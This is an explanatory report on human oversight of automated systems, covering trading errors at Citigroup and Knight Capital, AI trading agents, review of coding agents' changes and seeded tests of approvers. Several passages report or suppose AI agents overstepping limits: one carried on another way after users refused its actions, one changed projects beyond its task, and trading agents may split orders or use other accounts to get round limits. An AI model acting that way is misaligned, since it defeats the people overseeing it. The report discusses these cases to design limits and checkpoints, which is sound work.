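Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* credits automated systems with blocking 95 per cent of the basket and faults manual controls for missing the other 5 per cent. The contrast is fair, but it counts suspended orders as blocked. Nearly all of the suspended orders had already begun to trade, and staff had the authority to release them again. The rejection of $7 billion of orders was also partly luck, because it resulted from missing data and markets closed for a holiday.

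The hard blocks worked as designed but were too loose. The main one stopped any order in a single stock worth more than $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each. Citigroup cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million three days later.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by the time of the error it was set at $4 billion. London had no such block until 11 days after the error, when the firm introduced one at the same level. Even this limit would let through a basket 69 times its intended size, so it stops the largest errors but leaves many smaller ones to the soft warnings.

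The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the day. It sold about $100 million a minute, which gave the trader time to notice. If it had sent everything to the market at once, cancelling after 14 minutes would have achieved little.

### Monitoring that was slower than the trader

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders is on leave, and another desk takes over |
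| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings, and 284 alerts about large orders appear on the monitoring screen within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk report and sees an unexpected position |
| 09:10 | The trader cancels the order, after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the desk that has taken over |
| About 13:30 | The second team has had no reply and follows up |

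The desk that had taken over was normally responsible for monitoring clients' orders. While the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why, although the alerts on their screen linked all 284 orders to a single trader. The second team saw very little because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the error while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly.

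An earlier failure at Citigroup shows that monitoring can fail along with the control it depends on. In May 2021, a software fault switched off a control against duplicate orders, and the firm began sending about 600 orders a second for one share. Its monitoring staff did not notice because their alerts came from the disabled control. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million, which would take about half an hour at that rate. Monitoring therefore needs a data source that keeps working when the control fails, such as a count of the orders leaving the firm.

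### Knight Capital and the 97 e-mails

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, received a warning before the harm occurred. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events of 1 August 2012. Knight was updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

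From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did might have been reassured, since the wording suggested that the old function was off.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending small orders without recording that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

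Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, which they had to know already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

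Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. A linked limit would have made reaction time much less important, because:

**largest position = the smaller of the hard limit and (growth per minute × minutes until someone halts trading)**

Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totalled $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. If they grew steadily, halting after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million. A hard limit of $2 million would have stopped them after about a second, whether or not anyone was watching. A limit that low might also have blocked legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped them within a minute.

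Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so the technology was available. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A pause of five seconds

A halt can also help people who do not know what has gone wrong. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. One cause was a fund manager's algorithm that sold E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume doubled from 100,000 contracts to 200,000, its sales would double from 9,000 to 18,000. That made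 sense if higher volume meant more buyers, but much of the extra volume came from high-speed traders passing contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster into a market with few real buyers.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in these futures for five seconds, during which traders could still submit orders. Prices then stabilised and began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, so prices began to rise without anyone having stopped the seller.

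CME Group (2010) says the pause brought buyers back by letting participants enter, change or cancel orders. CME owns the exchange and has an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. The recovery was partial at first. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, while the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. It is also unclear how many of the returning buyers were people. In five seconds, a human trader could place an order they had already considered but could not investigate a crash, and trading programs could use the pause too.

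An official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The SEC chose a longer halt for individual shares. Under rules it approved in June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

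These pauses end automatically, which suits a market where thousands of people can respond. A fault inside one firm needs a halt, like Citigroup's suspensions, that lasts until someone decides to end it. If Knight's software had paused for five seconds, the faulty server would then have resumed buying.

### Limits that people set in advance

US and EU rules both require firms to decide, before their software starts trading, how much it may do. The main US rule is the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how firms should apply the EU rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

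| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | The broker's systems reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates | Hard blocks apply to price, order value, order volume, number of messages and repeated execution |
| During trading | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Staff monitor trading in real time and can suspend or end it |
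| Every year | The firm reviews its controls and the chief executive certifies them | The firm assesses its own compliance and senior management approves the result |

The EU also requires a kill function, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. It cannot undo completed trades. Someone must have the authority to use it, and it must work on the first attempt, which the cancellation at Citigroup did not.

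Limits on single orders are not enough when software splits a large order into many small ones. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total as well. If the original order is for *Q* shares and the software sends smaller orders *q₁* to *qₙ*, the check is:

*q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q*

At Knight, each small order could look normal while the total grew far beyond what customers had requested. This check would have caught the fault even if the people who set it up knew nothing about Power Peg.

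ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should require some active input, such as entering the order's details again. This is better than a single click, but Citigroup's trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field twice. Asking for the total value in dollars would have been more useful, because the software could have compared the answer with the order's actual value of $444 billion.

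A firm also cannot avoid these rules by having a person approve every order. If an algorithm has chosen an order's price, timing or quantity, ESMA still counts it as algorithmic trading, and the firm must have the hard blocks in place.

The annual certificate is itself a human checkpoint, and it failed at Knight. The chief executive was supposed to certify that the firm's controls complied with the US rule, but in March 2012 he signed a document stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him noticed the difference.

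### Who may change a limit

When people set a hard limit, they refuse in advance every order above it, so anyone who can raise the limit can withdraw that refusal. Raising it approves every order between the old level and the new one, including orders nobody has thought of yet. Approving a change to a limit therefore matters more than approving almost any single trade, although it may look like a routine settings change.

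One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. That may have been sensible then, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that it would have suspended more orders at 5 per cent. Citigroup restored the old threshold four days after the error.

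In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in little more than a year without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the total overstates the danger, but the system allowed all of them.

The US rule puts limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that customers cannot loosen the limits on their own orders. ESMA applies similar reasoning to a firm's own traders, who should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit with its risk and compliance staff. They also should not split an order to get round the block.

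Firms sometimes need to raise a limit quickly, for instance when a client has an unusually large but genuine order. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has found firms that changed limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, and temporary increases that were never reversed. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends documenting the approval and returning the limit to its original value. An automatic expiry is particularly useful because the original limit returns unless someone renews the increase. If Citigroup's 15 per cent threshold had expired after a month, someone would have had to justify keeping it.

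For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review the reasons. The review comes too late to stop the order, but it would show a firm which warnings its traders routinely dismiss.

### AI agents that trade

Regulators have mostly responded to AI agents by applying their existing rules. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to audit. Some firms are exploring agents that devise strategies and place orders with varying degrees of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has argued that AI needs no new regulatory regime, though he thinks the speed at which its errors could spread is new (FindKnowDo's *SEC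 Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*).

EU trading law does not mention AI specifically, but its hard blocks apply to trading that uses AI. ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual assessments and to be able to explain how it affects trading decisions. The AI Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply to it.

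In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents, which can trade without a person approving each transaction. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. An agent can spend only what the customer has put into a separate account (Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026)), so the deposit acts as a hard limit.

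This is a good checkpoint for ordinary investors because they make one decision, understand what is at stake and don't have to watch the agent. Robinhood warns that an agent may misread instructions and lose the whole deposit. According to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*, Robinhood planned to extend the service from shares to options, cryptocurrency and futures. The deposit protects customers less well in those markets, because some options and futures can lose more than the money put in.

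In June 2026, seven members of the US Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC about these services. They noted that disclosures for such services deny that the broker supervises or monitors the agents. They asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding and order size or procedures for approving trades, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported finding no public reply as of 13 August.

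The market access rule still requires a broker with access to an exchange to have its own limits, whether a person or an agent chose the order. But those limits are meant to protect the broker and the market, and an agent could lose a customer's entire savings without coming near them. The letter also raises the possibility that many agents built on similar models will buy or sell at the same time. Together they could move the price even if each stayed within its deposit, and then only a market-wide halt would help.

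Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such mistakes. Like the Citigroup error, this was a mistake about size. A hard limit on each payment, rather than on share orders, would have stopped it.

### How agents differ from older algorithms

The selling algorithm of 2010 followed one rule, so its owner could have predicted what it would do if volume doubled. An agent told to "reduce our exposure to European shares" chooses its own steps. It might sell shares, buy a contract that gains when they fall, or move money to another account, and it might choose differently the next day. This is a difference of degree, since Knight's software was not an AI agent either and still did something nobody intended.

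Testing is therefore less conclusive for agents. ESMA considers it good practice to retest an algorithm when its decision rules, data sources or machine-learning components change, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. For an agent, a new model version or a reworded instruction could amount to such a change. FINRA suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These records help a firm find out what went wrong, but they do not stop an order.

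Limits applied where orders leave the firm depend less on predicting the agent's behavior, because they apply to an order however the agent arrived at it. But they need to cover more ways around them than limits on older algorithms do. When an order exceeds a limit, an older algorithm typically stops or sends the order again, whereas an agent may split it, use another account or choose a different product with the same effect. The firm therefore needs a limit on the agent's combined exposure across orders, accounts and products, and the agent's login must not allow it to change any limit.

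A kill function should also revoke the agent's access to trading and payments before cancelling its orders, because the agent may otherwise treat the cancellations as a fault and place the orders again. A person then has to decide what to do with the positions the agent has built up, since selling them all at once could move the market again.

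## Agentic coding: plans, code review and release to production

Software teams have an advantage over trading firms, because a change to a program normally doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it. A team can let a coding agent run commands unattended, and a person can still stop the change at three points: when approving the plan, when reviewing the finished change (the pull request), and when authorising its release to production, the live system that customers use.

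Suppose an online shop asks its agent to clear out old delivery addresses. The agent plans a nightly job that deletes any address a customer has not used for two years. It writes the code, the tests pass, and the job goes live. But the shop's invoices look up addresses in the same table instead of storing their own copy, so old invoices that the shop has to keep for tax purposes lose their addresses. Nobody notices until the accountant opens one the following spring.

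### One change at three checkpoints

| | Plan | Pull request | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a refusal costs | A few minutes of the agent's work | A rewrite and another review | A delay, sometimes for other changes in the same release |
| What the team can still undo | Everything | Everything, unless accepting the change releases it automatically | The program, but not the deleted addresses |
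| What evidence the reviewer has | The agent's description of what it intends to do | The exact code and the test results | How the change behaves with real data and customers |

The plan is the easiest thing to reject, and Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans. An engineer who already knows how the invoices work could stop the address job with one sentence, but the plan mentions only addresses, so nobody else would learn about the invoices from it.

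Refusing a plan also rules out more than refusing a command. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and that it was unclear whether the agent still respected the limits. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An engineer who rejects the address plan can tell the agent not to delete addresses by any method. The agent may not follow that instruction, so its account also needs to be denied permission to delete live data.

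The pull request shows what the agent did, including work nobody requested. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. A reviewer can spot this in the list of changed files. The problem with the address job is harder to catch because the job's code does exactly what the plan described. The problem is in the invoice code, which the agent didn't touch, so the pull request doesn't show it. The tests pass because the test data contains no invoices older than two years.

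At release, the team can try the job on a copy of the live data and see which records it affects. This is the best evidence of the three, but the team gets it just before the deletion becomes permanent. In teams where accepting a pull request automatically triggers the release, the code reviewer is also authorising the release, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

### How developers choose when to look

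Most developers combine several kinds of oversight. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the oversight questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent interrupt or redirect agents while they work, 52 per cent check the result at the end, and 51 per cent set limits in advance. Forty per cent sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

The choice depends mainly on the stakes, since 70 per cent pay more attention when a task is important or risky. About a third supervise less closely once an agent has performed reliably several times. Deadlines also matter, and a developer with three hours to deliver something said "I'm not going to read anything" and described testing the result and shipping it if it worked.

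That developer would have released the address job, because it works. Of these methods, only limits set in advance still help when nobody has time to look. Watching the agent live is useful for steering it but would not have helped here, since no individual step looked wrong. Later review can catch the mistake only if it happens before the job first runs.

### Twice as many changes to review

Agents also affect review by producing more code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (those accepted into the shared code) per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April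 2026. By then, the company had labelled about 90 per cent of them as created by AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

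Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows where the extra changes went:

| | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

These counts are approximate because the shares and volumes may not start from exactly the same months. They suggest that people commented on more changes than before, but that most of the additional work went through with silent approval or no human review. Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. But if faulty changes are spread evenly, human reviewers can now catch at most 68 per cent of them. The company can exceed that only by sending the riskier changes to people.

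### Why a flat revert rate says little about review

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, did not rise. It even fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable. It is much weaker evidence that review still works, because a revert happens only after several other things have happened:

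**share reverted = share that are faulty × share of those that review misses × share of those that someone later notices and reverts**

Suppose 10 per cent of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 40 per cent of those, and the team later reverts half of the faulty changes that reviewers missed. The team then reverts 2 per cent of all changes. If better agents halve the share of faulty changes to 5 per cent, but hurried reviewers miss 80 per cent of them, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, even though reviewers now catch 20 per cent of faulty changes instead of 60 per cent.

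Growth in total pull requests can also hide a rise in reverts. In one of the study's estimates, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so the share that were reverts fell by about a fifth even though developers had more failures to undo.

Teams also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They did find that, within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than to open a new feature. That check would miss a fault that a colleague fixes or one that takes longer to appear, as in the address job, where the accountant finds the problem months later.

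### Changes that nobody else comments on

At that company, AI-written changes got at least as much attention as comparable human-written ones. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found the opposite in open-source projects. Among merged pull requests that people created with an agent's help, 79.0 per cent had no comment or review from another person, compared with 19.8 per cent of those that people created alone. For contributors with no earlier code in the project, changes made with an agent took an average of just over four hours to merge, compared with 3.7 days for changes made alone.

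The researchers suggest that people may be giving agents the easier tasks. Contributors may also have checked the agent's code before submitting it, which the record would not show. When agents submitted pull requests from their own accounts, people commented on or reviewed almost all of them, and the projects merged only 55 per cent. Maintainers may therefore be treating a person's name on a change as a sign that someone has already checked it.

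*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the explanation about easier tasks. Its sample of human-written pull requests was designed to resemble the AI-written ones. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the AI-written changes and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. The large gap that Gao and colleagues found may therefore reflect which changes they compared, although the two studies also counted reviews differently.

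The comments did differ in content. About 26 per cent of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2 per cent on human-written changes. A long discussion under a pull request can therefore contain little human judgement of the code.

Reviewers also comment less on code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46 per cent for other changes. Larger pull requests may explain part of the fall, since reviewers rarely comment in proportion to length. But the decline for both kinds of change suggests that reviewers are short of time, rather than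 simply trusting AI more than colleagues.

### A longer look at code labelled as AI-written

None of these records shows how many faults the reviewers caught. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) observed the reading more directly by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

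Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On the most time-consuming passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not indicate closer reading. Shorter jumps between the points where their eyes rested would have suggested that they were reading line by line, but the label did not shorten the jumps.

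The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them catch more. The effect might also fade in ordinary work, because a label on 90 per cent of a company's pull requests stands out much less than a label on one passage in a file.

The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some compared it with the code to check whether the tool had done what it was asked to do. Teams could easily do the same by attaching the original request to every pull request. At the shop, a reviewer who read "clear out old delivery addresses" might ask whether the requester meant to erase them from invoices too.

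Researchers have rarely measured directly how many faults people find in agents' code. In the experiment described earlier, programmers missed most of the hidden defects, but they had worked with the agent themselves. A colleague who sees the code for the first time could find more, or fewer for lack of context.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

One response to thin review is to require a more senior reviewer. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages on its retail website, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an e-mail in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently".

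According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot of the business. It named new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as one contributing factor.

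Amazon disputes most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements, and said in a blog post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also reports that an earlier version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. The published accounts do not show whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

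### What a senior reviewer adds

Whatever happened at Amazon, other companies may be considering the same rule. A senior sign-off always adds responsibility, because a second person has put their name to the change. It adds detection only if that person catches faults that the first reviewer missed:

*combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂*

Here *c₁* is the first reviewer's catch rate and *c₂* is the senior engineer's catch rate for the faults the first reviewer missed. If the first reviewer catches 40 per cent and the senior engineer catches half of the rest, together they catch 70 per cent. If the senior engineer trusts the first review and catches only 5 per cent of the rest, the total is 43 per cent, though the company has a senior person to hold responsible either way.

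In the experiments described earlier, advanced programmers caught more hidden defects than beginners, but a second crew member in the simulated cockpit made no measurable difference. A senior reviewer probably helps most when they examine the change independently and know something the first reviewer does not.

Knowledge of the affected system may matter more than rank. At the shop, the best reviewer for the address job is whoever maintains the invoices, even if that person joined last year. In the Amazon incident, a senior engineer who knew that the wiki page was out of date could have caught the error, but one who saw only a plausible change, with no mention of where the advice came from, might well have approved it.

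The rule also needs enough senior engineers. A senior engineer who signs off changes for three junior colleagues would have 132 pull requests to review a month, or about six per working day, if each colleague produced 44, as developers did at the company that He and colleagues studied. At half an hour each, the reviews would take three hours a day. The blog Last Week in AWS raised a similar objection to the peer reviews that Amazon's cloud division required after the Kiro outage, pointing out that those reviews depend on the people Amazon has been laying off.

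A rule for "AI-assisted" changes is also hard to keep narrow when agents write most of the code. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, October 2026) announced a revised guideline for Amazon's engineers that puts outcomes ahead of which tools they use. If sign-off followed the same principle, it would depend on what a change could damage. Code that deletes customer data would need approval from the person responsible for that data, whether an agent or an engineer wrote it, but a new button colour would not.

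In its rebuttal, Amazon blamed systems that had let one engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have". If that is right, Amazon needed not only a better reviewer but also a way to limit the damage from mistakes that passed review.

### What tests and staged release can catch

A reviewer reading code has to predict what it will do, whereas tests run it. An automated test suite can try thousands of inputs in minutes and repeat them just as thoroughly after every change. But it checks only what somebody thought to test. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both, so the agent that overlooked the invoices would be very unlikely to write a test for them.

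A staged release can catch some problems that nobody anticipated. The team first sends the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 1 per cent, while software compares its errors and delays with those of the old version. If errors or delays exceed a threshold, the software stops the release and restores the old version (a rollback). People make the important decision in advance, when they choose the threshold and the size of each stage.

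Whether a fault shows up in the first stage depends on how rare it is and how many requests the new version handles:

*chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Here *f* is the share of requests that trigger the fault and *n* is the number of requests. If one request in 10,000 triggers it, the chance of seeing the fault is about 10 per cent after 1,000 requests and 95 per cent after 30,000. A reviewer would have had to imagine that unusual request while reading. The first stage also limits the damage, since at a shop with 100,000 customers it exposes only 1,000 of them to the fault.

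The formula assumes the fault is equally likely at every stage, which is not true of faults that appear only under heavy load. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a bug that Microsoft introduced in July 2026 with a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The bug made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in production worldwide for more than three months before the outage in November. A small first stage would probably have missed it, because even the full release ran for months without triggering it. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so this weakness affects human-written code too.

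Monitoring also misses harm that produces no errors. The address job runs quickly, returns no error messages and makes the database smaller. Every figure on the team's screen would look normal or slightly better. To catch the problem, someone would have to add a check on the business records, such as the number of invoices without an address.

### Deleted data

A rollback restores the previous version of the program but not the data the new version changed. If the shop rolls back the address job after one night, no more addresses disappear, but the deleted ones are still missing. A staged release reduces the number of customers affected but does not protect those in the first stage. Sometimes the rollback itself fails because the new version has stored data in a form that the old version cannot read.

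Backups help if they are separate from the live system and somebody has practised restoring them. Even then, if the shop restored last night's copy of the whole database, it would lose today's orders. If it discovered the missing addresses in spring, it would have to recover them from a copy made before the job first ran, without overwriting months of newer records.

A better design makes the deletion reversible for 15 months. The nightly job could mark old addresses as deleted and hide them from customers, but keep the records. If the accountant finds a problem in spring, an engineer can restore the addresses in minutes. Only the final erasure is irreversible, and it can be a separate change with its own approval. The approver would see how many records will be erased and which invoices still use them.

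The waiting period has to be longer than it usually takes someone to notice a fault. Thirty days would be plenty for a fault that stops customers from ordering, but too short for one that shows up only in the annual accounts. If privacy law requires the shop to erase an address sooner, the shop should first copy the address onto every invoice that needs it.

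## Measuring a checkpoint and choosing which decisions people keep

The online shop now has someone to approve the final erasure of old addresses, but it does not know whether that person would notice a bad request. Waiting for real mistakes would take too long, because harmful requests are rare and nobody counts the ones that get through. The shop can instead run seeded tests, placing known bad requests among real ones and counting how many the approver refuses. It should also record how long each decision takes, have someone check past refusals, and compare the results with what approving every request would have produced.

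### Known threats among real baggage

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. If it was, the stored image disappears and the screener examines the bag again. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

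Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. Test images appeared on 2.9 per cent of bags. While average scores stayed below 90 per cent, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8. A standard formula predicts how reliability *r* changes when each person takes *k* times as many tests:

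*new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Doubling the number of tests would raise 0.7 to 0.82.

The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners with higher scores on the projected images found more of the smuggled items, but screeners as a group found 79 per cent of them, a lower rate than for the projected images. A catch rate from seeded tests is therefore useful for comparing reviewers, screens or months, but it probably overstates how much real harm a reviewer would catch.

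### What 30 tests can establish

Suppose the company with the subscription agent slips 30 bad requests into the office manager's queue, and the manager refuses four. The measured catch rate is 13 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 31 per cent. If the true rate were 4 per cent, the manager would refuse four or more of the 30 in only about one trial in 40, and four or fewer refusals would be just as unlikely if the true rate were 31 per cent. Even if the manager refused all 30, the interval would extend down to about 88 per cent.

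With 40 refusals in 300 tests, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 18 per cent. At the airport's rate of roughly three tests per hundred items, 30 tests take about 1,000 requests and 300 take about 10,000. A company can reach those numbers sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but the pooled figure describes the checkpoint as a whole rather than any one reviewer. The interval will be too narrow if a few people take most of the tests, because one inattentive reviewer can miss dozens of them for the same reason.

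### Time, refusals and the alternative of approving everything

The time between a request and its answer is easy to record. Nobody can check a 20-line command in one second, so a very short time suggests that the approver didn't read it properly. But a long time doesn't show careful reading, because the approver may have been doing something else. Comparing the same person's times on risky and routine requests helps. If both take two seconds, the approver is probably not distinguishing between them.

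Someone other than the approver should later judge every refusal and a random sample of approvals, without seeing the original decision. They should record whether the action would have done harm and whether the agent caused the same effect another way. Judges will sometimes disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an AI model labelled 125 coding-agent actions while playing three different reviewers. It judged 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People might agree more or less often, so the company should have two judges label the same cases and report how often they differ.

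With these judgements, the company can compare the checkpoint with approving everything:

**net benefit = harm prevented by refusals − cost of wrong refusals − cost of the approver's time**

Suppose 10,000 requests include ten harmful ones that would cost £5,000 each. The approver spends 20 seconds on each request at £40 an hour, which comes to about £2,200. They also refuse 3 per cent of the harmless requests, and each wrong refusal wastes £10 of someone's time, which adds about £3,000.

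| Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of the checkpoint | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (bottom of the interval) | £2,000 | £5,200 | −£3,200 |
| 13.3% (4 of 30) | £6,700 | £5,200 | £1,500 |
| 31% (top of the interval) | £15,500 | £5,200 | £10,300 |

After 30 tests, the company cannot tell whether the approvals are worth having, because the break-even catch rate of about 10 per cent is well inside the interval.

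For low-stakes actions, the company can measure the benefit more directly by reviewing only a random share of them, as in the customer-support experiment. It cannot do this with actions that might cause serious harm, but it can run the actions reviewers refused on a copy of the system to see what would have happened.

### Making tests safe and hard to recognise

A test must never carry out the action it describes. Anthropic ensured this in its tester study by changing only the text of the prompt. On a live system, this method means the person approves one action while the software runs another that nobody has reviewed. It is safer to add the test as an extra request that triggers no action, and to show the real request separately. Airports take the same precaution when they have the screener examine the bag again.

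A test can also do harm if the approver thinks it is real. A manager who sees a request to send the customer list to a stranger may revoke the agent's passwords and wake someone in IT, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the manager answers. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. If a manager refuses a real request, the software should therefore state clearly that the request was real, and someone should investigate it.

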